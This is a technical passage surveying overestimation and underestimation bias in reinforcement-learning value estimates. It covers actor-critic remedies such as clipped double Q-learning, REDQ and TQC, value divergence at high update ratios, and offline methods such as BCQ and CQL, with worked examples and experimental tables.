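Li and colleagues propose a compromise that uses one table to select the K best actions and then takes the other table's highest estimate among them. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it is an ordinary maximum. With 80 actions, K = 6 reduced the average error to −0.6. The best K depended on the number of actions, and finding it this precisely required knowing the true value.

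Li and colleagues then tested deep networks on six small games, including simplified versions of Atari games, and multiplied the number of actions by 20 or 40. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in four of the six games. The new method achieved the highest score in every game, but only after they chose the best of seven values of K for each game. In Asterix, K = 3 scored 8.6, compared with 5.6 for DQN, while K = 2 scored only 1.0. They did not measure the gap between estimates and returns in these experiments, so the results do not show whether the successful settings worked by reducing bias.

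## Experiments with learned policies over continuous actions

In many control problems an action consists of continuous quantities, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Finding the largest estimate among infinitely many actions is usually impractical, so researchers train a second network, the actor, to choose an action π(s) in each state s. The value network, or critic, then learns from the target

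r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

This target evaluates a policy and contains no maximum. Zero-mean errors in the critic would average out if the actor's choices did not depend on them. But training adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic estimates high values, and some of those values are high only because of errors.

### How the actor finds positive errors

Suppose an action is a single number a with true value −a², so the best action is 0. The critic's estimate is −a² + εa, where ε is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. For any fixed action, the error εa averages zero.

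The actor starts at a = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.1. The slope of the critic's estimate there is ε, so the action moves to 0.05 if ε is positive and to −0.05 if it is negative. The error at the new action is 0.1ε² = 0.025 in both cases. If the actor continues to the critic's maximum, at a = ε/2, the error grows to 0.125. Half of this error is the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds the optimal value of 0, and the other half is the true value lost by choosing a worse action.

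Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a more general result. They compared two possible updates of the same actor. One follows the gradient of the critic's estimates, and the other follows the gradient of the true values, which a real learner does not know. Both steps are small and have the same length. Averaged over states, the argument is a chain of three inequalities:

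critic's value of the critic-guided actions
≥ critic's value of the truth-guided actions
≥ true value of the truth-guided actions
≥ true value of the critic-guided actions

The first inequality holds because a small step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's value at least as much as any other step of that length. The last holds for the same reason, with true values in place of estimates. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate the truth-guided actions on average. Together they imply that the critic's value for the actions the actor moves to is at least their true value.

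The middle assumption can fail if the critic's estimates start too low. The proof by Lee and colleagues that Q-learning's average error is never negative has the same weakness. The argument here also covers only one actor update and does not give the size of the bias. In it, the true value of a new action is the value of taking that action once and then following the old policy. If the critic-guided and truth-guided updates may differ in length, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stricter condition, that the critic is correct on average for a range of policies between the current one and the truth-guided one.

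### From TD errors to bias and variance

The critic never matches its targets exactly. Let δ(s,a) be the remaining TD error, the average target minus the estimate:

δ(s,a) = r + γE[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a)

Solving for Q(s,a) and substituting the same expression for each later estimate gives

Q(s_t,a_t) = E[ Σ_i γ^(i−t) (r_i − δ_i) ]

where the sum runs over all steps i from t onwards. The critic's estimate is therefore the expected return minus the discounted sum of the TD errors that the policy will encounter. If every estimate exceeds its target by the same amount, the excess accumulates over the effective horizon, as it does along Thrun and Schwartz's path to a goal.

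If the TD errors instead average zero and are independent, they add variance but no bias, as in Anschel and colleagues' calculation for DQN. The actor's next update can then turn this variance into bias, because it favours actions whose errors happen to be positive.

Fujimoto and colleagues examined this interaction in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After each update, the target network moves a fraction τ of the way towards the current network, so with τ = 1 there is effectively no separate target network. With a fixed policy, τ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 led to similar value estimates, although τ = 1 made them more volatile. When the actor kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged strongly if the target network moved quickly. Both setups used bootstrapping and a neural network, so the divergence also required an actor that responded to the critic's errors.

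### Taking the smaller of two estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), then a leading actor-critic method, for overestimation. They compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. DDPG clearly overestimated values in both Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

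"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" first tested remedies from discrete-action learning. A version of Double DQN used the current actor to choose the next action and the target critic to evaluate it. It overestimated about as much as DDPG, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks stay similar. Training two actors and two critics, with each critic evaluating the other's actor, reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. The two critics learned from the same replay buffer and appeared in each other's targets, so their errors were not independent.

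Their own solution, clipped double Q-learning, uses the smaller of two critics' estimates:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′,π(s′)), Q₂(s′,π(s′)))

If the two critics estimate the next action's value at 5 and 3, the target uses the lower estimate, 3. In practice, a single actor learns from the first critic, and both critics learn from the same target.

Fujimoto and colleagues combined this target with two other changes in twin delayed DDPG (TD3). TD3 updates the actor half as often as the critics, so the critics have time to reduce their errors first. It also adds a little random noise to the next action in the target, so that a narrow peak in the critics' estimates has less influence.

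With lookup tables, clipped double Q-learning converges to Q* under the usual conditions. Both tables move towards the same target, so every update shrinks the difference between them, and eventually it no longer matters which estimate is smaller.

### The minimum has its own bias

Before the tables agree, or if network errors persist, the minimum can be too low. Let X and Y be the errors of the two critics for the same action. Then

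min(X,Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2

The minimum of two errors X and Y equals (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2. If both errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the first term averages zero. If they are also independent, |X − Y| averages 2σ/√π, so the minimum averages −σ/√π, or about −0.56σ. This bias is the same size as the maximisation bias for two equally good actions, but has the opposite sign.

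The actor's search can offset this underestimation by selecting actions whose values one or both critics overestimate. The next table gives the bias of the minimum in units of σ, again assuming independent normal errors.

| Average excess of the first critic | Bias if the second critic is unbiased | Bias if both have the same excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.44 |
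| 2 | −0.05 | +1.44 |

The minimum of the two critics' estimates is never too high on average if one critic is unbiased, however much the other overestimates. It can still be too high if the actor has found actions that both critics overrate. Correlated errors also weaken the correction. The minimum of two unbiased estimates is too low by only 0.18σ when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 0.06σ when the correlation is 0.99.

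Bootstrapping accumulates a negative bias just as it does a positive one. If γ = 0.99 and the target in every state uses a next value that is too low by 0.56σ, the estimates eventually become too low by about 56σ.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors. This holds for actions the actor rejects, but taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also lowers the value of the chosen action, which enters the target. The minimum also penalises actions for which the critics' estimates differ. Fujimoto and colleagues count this as a benefit because it leads to safer updates, but it can keep the agent from trying actions it has little data on.

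### Which tasks benefit from clipping

Fujimoto and colleagues trained several versions of their agent for a million steps on four simulated robots, with ten runs each. The table gives average returns at the end of training. "Retuned DDPG" uses their network design and settings but none of TD3's three changes.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
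| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN target instead of clipping | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Two actors and two critics instead of clipping | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Removing clipping lowered the return by 80% in Ant and by about 44% in Hopper and Walker2d, but raised it slightly in HalfCheetah. Adding clipping to retuned DDPG lowered the HalfCheetah return by 23%. The best agent in HalfCheetah used the Double DQN target, which had reduced overestimation very little in the other tasks.

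In Hopper, clipping made little difference to retuned DDPG but nearly doubled the return when the agent also had TD3's other two changes. The benefit of reducing overestimation therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm. In HalfCheetah, DDPG with its original settings achieved a return of only 3,163, and most of TD3's advantage over this version came from the new network design and settings.

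Clipping also helped in later ablations on locomotion tasks. *ADDQ* compared clipping with a single estimator, a double estimator and its own method, which adapts between those two, and all three performed far worse than clipping on simulated robots. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) combines clipped targets with a distributional critic, which predicts the distribution of returns rather than only their average. On three locomotion tasks, removing either component clearly lowered performance, and removing both lowered it most.

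### Random pairs from ten critics

Taking the minimum can make the estimates too low. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced REDQ, a method that makes the amount of pessimism adjustable. REDQ trains N critics but takes the minimum over only M of them, drawn at random for each update. The actor learns from the average of all N critics. The usual setting is N = 10 and M = 2.

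REDQ builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which samples actions from a learned distribution and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping them varied. Later versions of SAC include clipped double Q-learning. To learn more from the same data, REDQ makes 20 updates for each new sample, compared with one in standard SAC.

Chen and colleagues proved that the average bias of the target depends on M but not on N, assuming independent errors that average zero. With M = 1 the bias is zero or positive. It falls or stays the same as M grows, and for bounded, nonzero errors it eventually becomes negative. Raising N while keeping M fixed can therefore reduce random variation without making the target more pessimistic. For a single action with normal errors, the minimum averages −0.56σ with M = 2, −0.85σ with M = 3 and −1.54σ with M = 10.

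Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with two other agents that also made 20 updates per sample. They measured the average bias relative to the policy's returns and the standard deviation of the bias across states and actions, since only an uneven bias changes the actor's choices. In Ant, SAC's average bias fluctuated during training, and its bias varied widely between states and actions. Averaging all the critics without taking a minimum reduced this variation and improved learning. REDQ had a small, nearly constant underestimate with very little variation, and it learned fastest.

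In Ant, the bias fell as M increased, as expected. The researchers also tried fractional settings such as M = 1.5, which uses one critic for half the updates and two for the rest. M = 2 performed best overall, while larger values caused strong underestimation that made learning difficult. A version of Maxmin Q-learning, which takes the minimum over all critics, became unstable with more than three of them, although Lan and colleagues had used larger ensembles successfully in small games with few actions.

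Methods with similar average bias did not always perform similarly. One variant replaced REDQ's random choice of critics with an average of the target over every possible pair. Like REDQ, it had a slight negative bias, but it did much worse in Ant and about equally well in the other three tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random choice may help exploration or reduce overfitting.

### Dropping the highest predictions

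Taking a minimum over whole critics gives only coarse control over the bias. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a finer method, truncated quantile critics (TQC). Each critic predicts 25 numbers, called atoms, that represent the distribution of possible returns. TQC pools the atoms of five critics, drops the highest ones and uses the rest in the target.

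For example, suppose there are two critics with three atoms each. The first predicts returns of 1, 4 and 10, and the second predicts 2, 5 and 20. The average of all six is 7. Dropping the two highest, 10 and 20, lowers the average to 3. Clipped double Q-learning would use 5, the lower of the two critics' averages.

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested from zero to five dropped atoms per critic and chose the best number for each task.

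| Task | Best number of dropped atoms, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 |
| Walker2d | 2 |
| Ant | 2 |
| Humanoid | 2 |
| Hopper | 5 |

With these settings, TQC had a higher average return than SAC and TD3 in all five tasks. In HalfCheetah it averaged 18,090, compared with 12,410 for SAC. TQC dropped no atoms in that task, so the improvement must have come from other changes, such as larger networks, more critics or predicting distributions. This agrees with the TD3 ablation, in which TD3 scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah without clipping.

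TQC is stronger evidence than REDQ that the best amount of pessimism depends on the task, because REDQ used M = 2 in all its main tasks and Chen and colleagues varied M mostly in Ant. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed adjusting the number of dropped atoms automatically because of this sensitivity.

Truncation in TQC also penalises real randomness in the returns, because high atoms can represent good outcomes that are possible as well as overestimation. If returns are normally distributed and the critics predict that distribution perfectly, dropping the top 8% of atoms still makes the average too low by about 0.16 standard deviations of the return.

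### Values that run away despite the minimum

Making many updates per sample can cause a much larger error. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case that Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The agent collects 1,000 random samples in a simple task, spinning an object with a robotic finger. SAC then makes 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on these samples before collecting more data.

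The value estimates started out reasonable but rose far above any possible return, even for the states and actions in the data. More updates led to larger values and worse later performance. Nikishin and colleagues had attributed such failures to overfitting the early data. Hussing and colleagues point out that an overfitted critic should at least be accurate on the data it has seen, and this one was not. Most agents could recover, but only after many new samples.

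SAC already used the minimum of two critics, so clipping was not enough to prevent the growth. This is expected if the error comes mainly from feedback, because both critics learn from the same target. When they rise together, the smaller estimate is nearly as inflated as the larger one.

To find the cause, Hussing and colleagues then penalised the actor for choosing actions unlike those in the data. The values grew much less, though still too much. This suggests that overestimates of unfamiliar actions started the growth, which is consistent with the actor-critic argument.

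The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, then amplified the overestimation. SAC normally uses Adam, which combines a running average of past gradients with a rescaling based on their squares. Replacing Adam with gradient descent that used only the running average almost eliminated the divergence, while an optimiser that used only the rescaling made it worse. These tests used a smoother activation function than the main experiments because the actor diverged with the original one.

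The researchers' remedy was to divide the critic's last hidden layer by its length. If φ is this layer's output and w is the vector of final weights, the estimate becomes

Q(s,a) = w·φ/‖φ‖

With this normalisation, the absolute value of an estimate cannot exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector w, so earlier layers cannot inflate the estimate on their own. This prevented the runaway values completely, and the agent began to learn as soon as it received new data. The estimates also had about the right scale. Their average was about a tenth of the undiscounted return, as expected with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

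Values also diverged in ordinary training with 32 updates per sample, sometimes late in a run. Divergence was especially likely on tasks where early rewards were small and uninformative. On 15 control tasks, normalised agents with 8 updates per sample performed about as well as standard agents that used 32 updates and periodically reset their networks, then relearned from stored data. Normalisation also made it possible to learn to control a simulated dog, a task on which SAC with resets did no better than chance.

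Since normalisation controlled the growth in value estimates, Hussing and colleagues tried removing the second critic. In hopper-hop, a one-legged robot task from a different benchmark, the single-critic agent outperformed both the two-critic agent and SAC with resets. The two-critic agent had become stuck, probably because its value estimates were too low. But using a single critic helped in only a few tasks and made learning unstable in others. They conclude that the bias that clipping corrects and the runaway growth are probably separate problems, and that agents need a remedy for both.

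### Overestimation, overfitting and loss of plasticity

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared remedies for three problems. Overfitting means that the critic predicts stored data better than new data. Loss of plasticity means that a network gradually becomes less able to learn. They tested SAC with remedies from three groups, each of which also had a "none" option:

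- **pessimism:** clipped double Q-learning or one of two methods that adjust the amount of pessimism during training
- **network regularisation:** layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how much a layer can amplify its input) or weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero)
- **plasticity:** periodic resets, a different activation function or a different optimiser

Nauman and colleagues ran each of the resulting 64 combinations ten times on 14 tasks, with 2 and with 16 updates per sample. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and mostly involved locomotion. The other seven came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects.

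The adjustable methods generalize the minimum by subtracting β times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from their average. For estimates of 10 and 14, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so β = 1 gives 10, the smaller estimate, and β = 0 gives 12. One method switches between these two settings according to the agent's returns and was the most successful of the pessimism methods on the Control Suite. The other adjusts β according to the critics' estimated error and was the least reliable method in the study.

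Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. When an agent already had network regularisation or resets, adding pessimism usually lowered its performance. Clipping was effective in the locomotion tasks overall, but it clearly hurt performance in MetaWorld. It also hurt performance in two locomotion tasks, quadruped-run and hopper-hop. Other regularisation compensated for this in quadruped-run, but neither resets nor layer normalisation did in hopper-hop.

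No form of regularisation was best everywhere. Layer normalisation was essential for the dog tasks but performed very poorly in MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked best. With 16 updates per sample, periodic resets were the most reliable remedy across both benchmarks. The results did not carry over clearly to agents that learn from images. In a small test with three runs per task, layer normalisation raised the average return from 75 to 116 in hopper-hop but lowered it from 173 to 88 in acrobot-swingup.

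Outside the dog tasks, overestimation correlated more strongly with performance than any other quantity measured, and agents that overestimated more earned lower returns. In the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor of performance, even though overestimation was highest there. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after an agent has overcome more basic learning problems.

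These correlations do not show which problem came first. A worsening policy can widen the gap between estimates and returns, and exploding gradients could inflate the values and damage the policy at the same time. The comparison of remedies is better evidence because the experimenters controlled which remedy was applied. It shows that much of the overestimation in these agents depended on how the network learned, and that a more pessimistic target was often not the best way to reduce it.

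Clipping harms performance in some tasks, but the actor's search for positive errors may still be important. Regularisation can reduce both the errors the actor finds and the feedback that enlarges them, as the theory of layer normalisation suggests. Once those errors are small, there is little positive bias for the minimum to cancel, so taking it mostly adds negative bias.

### Starting with a maximum and ending without one

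A target closer to a maximum can speed up learning, because a critic that only evaluates the current policy cannot approach the optimal values until the actor has improved. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* tested whether an agent could use a maximising target early in training, when speed and exploration matter most, and a policy-evaluating target later, when the bias would do more harm.

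To avoid searching over all actions, the method trains the critic with an expectile loss. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1−τ)u² when it is negative. (This τ is unrelated to the speed of the target network.) At τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally, and the best estimate is the average target. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the highest target. For example, if the target is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the estimate that minimizes the expected loss is 5 for τ = 0.5 and 9 for τ = 0.9.

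The researchers applied this loss to SAC and lowered τ steadily to 0.5 over three million steps. The table gives average scores on ten locomotion tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Value of τ | Held fixed | Lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary SAC) | 658 | – |
| 0.7 | 731 | 720 |
| 0.8 | 683 | 742 |
| 0.9 | 588 | 746 |
| 0.95 | 365 | 736 |

Larger fixed values of τ produced more overestimation, and scores fell sharply above 0.7. With a gradual transition, the starting value of τ hardly mattered, and the bias ended close to that of ordinary SAC. The gradual transition raised TD3's average score from 493 to 740. In the manipulation tasks, it also improved SAC but helped TD3 only slightly.

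A high τ also made the actor's choices more varied early in training, which supports the idea that the bias encourages exploration. But a fixed τ of 0.7 also beat ordinary SAC, even though it kept the extra bias throughout training. Both agents used the minimum of two critics, so the moderately higher τ may have helped by offsetting some of the resulting pessimism. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of a maximising target from the benefit of reducing pessimism.

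### What current agents use

*A Tutorial* (2025) describes clipped double Q-learning as widely used in actor-critic methods, but notes that feature normalisation and resets could replace such corrections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents SAC with the minimum of two target critics. Its reasoning is similar to that of Fujimoto and colleagues: underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, but overestimation can draw the actor towards actions that only appear good.

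## Experiments on fixed datasets

If an agent that gathers its own data overestimates an action's value, it tries the action, and the disappointing reward lowers the estimate. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning removes this correction, because the learner receives a fixed set of transitions that another policy recorded and cannot collect more. An inflated estimate for an action outside the dataset can therefore persist indefinitely, and every update that bootstraps from it spreads the error. This makes fixed datasets a good setting for studying how errors compound.

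A learner trained on a fixed dataset can make errors because of poor coverage or statistical noise. Coverage errors affect actions that rarely appear in the data, and collecting more data from the same policy may never reduce them. Statistical noise shrinks as the dataset grows, because it comes from actions that do appear in the data but have too few random outcomes to average out.

### One overrated action

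Suppose three states form a line and γ = 0.9. The dataset contains three transitions: moving from state 1 to state 2, moving from state 2 to state 3, and finishing in state 3. Only finishing earns a reward of 1, and the other two transitions earn 0. An agent could also swerve in state 3, which ends the episode with no reward, but the dataset has no example of this. The estimates for the three recorded actions start at their correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The estimate for swerving starts at 10.

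In each round, an offline learner and an online learner update their value estimates for the recorded actions with a step size of 0.5, using the previous round's estimates. If the online learner's estimate for swerving is higher than its estimate for finishing, it also swerves once and moves the swerving estimate halfway towards the reward of 0.

| Round | Offline: swerve | Offline: state 2 | Offline: state 1 | Online: swerve | Online: state 2 | Online: state 1 |
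|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.95 | 0.81 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.98 | 2.63 | 2.5 | 4.73 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.99 | 4.46 | 1.25 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.49 | 5.82 | 0.63 | 2.31 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.75 | 6.73 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.99 | 8.02 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The online learner swerves four times, after which its estimate for finishing is higher than its estimate for swerving. Its error still spreads back to state 1, but it fades. The offline learner's estimates approach 9 and 8.1, ten times the true values. After ten rounds, its estimate for state 1 is within 0.1 of its target but 7.2 above the true value, so the TD error can be small even when the overestimate is large. Adding a million more copies of the same three transitions would not correct the overestimate.

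Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a general version of this result for lookup tables. Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a modified problem, in which transitions occur as often as they do in the data and any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. These artificial rewards are coverage errors, and the differences between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities are statistical noise. In a deterministic environment, one example of each recorded transition removes the noise, but the artificial rewards for unrecorded actions remain.

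A neural network has no separate starting estimate for each action. It extrapolates from the recorded actions, and its estimates for unrecorded ones keep changing as it learns.

### Learning from another agent's data

Extrapolation error, as Fujimoto and colleagues define it, arises when the policy being learned takes actions unlike those in the data. They list three causes: missing data, inaccurate transition frequencies, and training that gives too little weight to the states and actions the new policy would visit. The errors can be positive or negative, but choosing actions with a maximum or an actor favours the positive ones.

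Their main experiments trained DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier, on the simulated robot Hopper without letting it act. It learned from three kinds of data:

- **final buffer:** all the transitions from another DDPG agent's million training steps, with strong random noise in its actions
- **concurrent:** the growing buffer of another DDPG agent, with both agents training on it at the same time
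- **imitation:** a million transitions from a fully trained agent

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, so the statistical noise in the data was the same for both. The offline agent still did worse in every trial, while the other agent's estimates stayed stable. The difference between them was that only the agent gathering the data could test the actions it overrated.

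Good data did not prevent the problem. In the imitation case, the agent soon learned to take actions the expert had not taken, because their extrapolated values were higher. But DDPG learned two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 random steps. That dataset was 200 times smaller and so presumably noisier, but random actions were enough to cover these small problems.

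Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example with no noise. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and every other choice earns 0. The data show the optimal behaviour, which alternates between action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second. A kernel method, which estimates values from similar recorded examples, has only one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0. Both are correct for the recorded pairs, but the resulting policy chooses action 1 in both states, and it earns nothing in the second.

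Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), chooses only among actions similar to recorded ones. In the line of three states, it would exclude swerving and keep the correct values. With a lookup table and deterministic transitions, it finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided the data contain complete trajectories. The neural-network version produced stable values and matched or outperformed the data-gathering policy in every task. When the researchers let it choose actions less similar to the recorded ones in the imitation task, its values became less stable and its performance fell, which supports their explanation.

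The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained agents on Atari data from a single policy and found that existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an online DQN.

### More data of the same kind

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested whether overfitting to a small sample caused the failure by training SAC on different amounts of expert data for HalfCheetah. The agent's returns were negative while its value estimates were very large and positive, and adding samples did not eliminate this gap, as it should have if overfitting were the cause. More expert data reduces statistical noise but adds few examples of the mistakes an expert avoids.

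Kumar and colleagues also found that ordinary off-policy learning often did well on data from a random policy, which contains all kinds of actions. Scores on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, show the same contrast. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table gives scores for SAC and for behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.

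| Robot | SAC, random data | SAC, medium data | SAC, expert data | Behaviour cloning, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.5 | −4.3 | −1.9 | 107.0 |
| Hopper | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 109.0 |
| Walker2d | 4.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 125.7 |

SAC learned more from random data than from expert data on all three robots. The expert data contained enough information to act well, since imitation succeeded. Random data still gave poor policies, partly because a robot that moves at random seldom reaches the states that matter for walking.

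Staying close to the data can also exclude better policies. The 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues bounds a policy's loss by two terms, one that grows with the concentrability coefficient of the permitted policies and one that grows with the value lost by excluding better policies. If the data policy is nearly random, a learner that has to imitate its action frequencies will also act nearly at random. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed BEAR, which discourages actions outside the data but lets the learner choose freely among those inside. BEAR learned from random, medium and expert data, whereas BCQ performed poorly on random data. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs, though.

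### One step of policy improvement

Most offline methods alternate between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy. After the first improvement, they have to evaluate a policy that did not gather the data. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested stopping after that first improvement. Their one-step method estimates the values of the data-gathering policy, whose actions the dataset covers by construction, and then improves the policy once, with a penalty for departing from the data.

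They compared this method with two others that used the same penalty. The multi-step version repeats the full cycle several times, and the iterative version alternates single gradient steps, as actor-critic methods usually do. All three had the same number of settings to choose from, and each score is an average over ten runs.

| Dataset | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
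| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One step was clearly better on the medium datasets, but further steps helped on random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) independently found that evaluating the policy only once was competitive on part of D4RL.

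Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the result by treating errors in the updates as extra rewards, which accumulate like the TD errors of an actor-critic method. If the errors depend mainly on the dataset, they stay roughly the same from one policy to the next. Each round of policy improvement moves the policy towards positive errors, and the next round of evaluation carries those errors to earlier states. The researchers call this iterative error exploitation.

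One example is a grid with one good state, where the reward is always 1, and many bad states, where rewards are random with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The dataset contains 100 trajectories of 100 steps. All errors in this example are statistical, since they come from averaging too few rewards. Coverage still affects their size, because rarely visited states have noisier averages. With many bad states, a few look good by chance, and repeated policy improvement moves the policy towards them.

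A second experiment separates the effect of repeatedly using the same errors from the difficulty of evaluating an unfamiliar policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies during iterative training on HalfCheetah and evaluated each with a new network trained on independent data from the same data-gathering policy. The new networks' squared error still rose as the policies moved away from the data. But like the second set of estimates in a double estimator, the new networks did not have the original network's strong positive bias.

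The difference cannot be due to broader coverage, because the fresh dataset came from the same policy. It may be due to the new sample, the new network or both, since the original network also had errors left over from earlier rounds.

Repeated improvement also spreads correct information about rewards, which helps when the data cover enough actions to keep errors small. In a test that mixed random and medium data for HalfCheetah, surprisingly little medium data was enough for the one-step method to perform better. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) keeps the value learning of existing algorithms unchanged and studies only how the actor improves.

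### What the conservative penalty bounds

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method in the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, lowers the values of suspicious actions instead of forbidding them. Its most common version adds this penalty to the usual squared TD error:

α [ log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions ]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and the first term is a smooth version of the maximum. In state 3 of the earlier example, finishing has an estimate of 1 and swerving an estimate of 10, so the penalty is about 10 − 1 = 9. The first term lowers almost only the estimate for swerving, while the second term raises the estimate for finishing. If both estimates were 1, the penalty would lower swerving and raise finishing only half as strongly.

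The theory is easiest to follow for a fixed policy π and a lookup table. Let β(a|s) be the share of the data in state s with action a. The estimate that minimises the penalised loss is then

target − α (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose the dataset has left 80% of the time and right 20%, while π chooses each half the time. With α = 1, the estimate for left is 0.375 above its target and the estimate for right is 1.5 below. Averaged over π's choices, the estimate is 0.56 too low. This average shortfall equals

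α Σ_a (π(a|s) − β(a|s))² / β(a|s)

which is never negative. Like any bias in the target, it accumulates through bootstrapping.

CQL therefore keeps the average estimate under the current policy from exceeding that policy's true value, rather than Q*, in each state in the dataset. The estimate for a common action such as left can still be too high. A stricter version of the penalty leaves out the upward push and bounds every action's estimate, but it makes the estimates much lower.

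With a finite dataset, α has to be large enough to outweigh a term for statistical noise, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. If π equals β, the average penalty is zero, so it cannot offset any noise. The proof also assumes that every action occurs at least once in every recorded state, so it excludes unseen actions. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to a simplified model of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

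They checked the bound on three Hopper datasets by subtracting the policy's actual discounted return from its predicted value.

| Hopper data | CQL | Stricter penalty | Minimum of 2 networks | Minimum of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,500 |
| Medium | −7.5 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

CQL underestimated values in all three cases, but by much less than the stricter version did. Taking the minimum of several networks' estimates, as in clipped double Q-learning, was not nearly enough to prevent overestimation. If the networks had independent errors averaging zero, the minimum of 20 estimates would be too low by almost two standard deviations on average for any fixed action. The networks probably shared much of their error, because an inflated target raises all their estimates.

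### The cost of too much pessimism

The ratio π/β makes the penalty severe for rare actions. If the policy always takes an action that makes up half the data in a state, the action's estimated value falls by α. If the same action makes up 1% of the data, the estimate falls by 99α, even if the dataset is so large that the action's value is known precisely. The penalty depends on the action's relative frequency, which is an imperfect measure of how reliable the estimate is.

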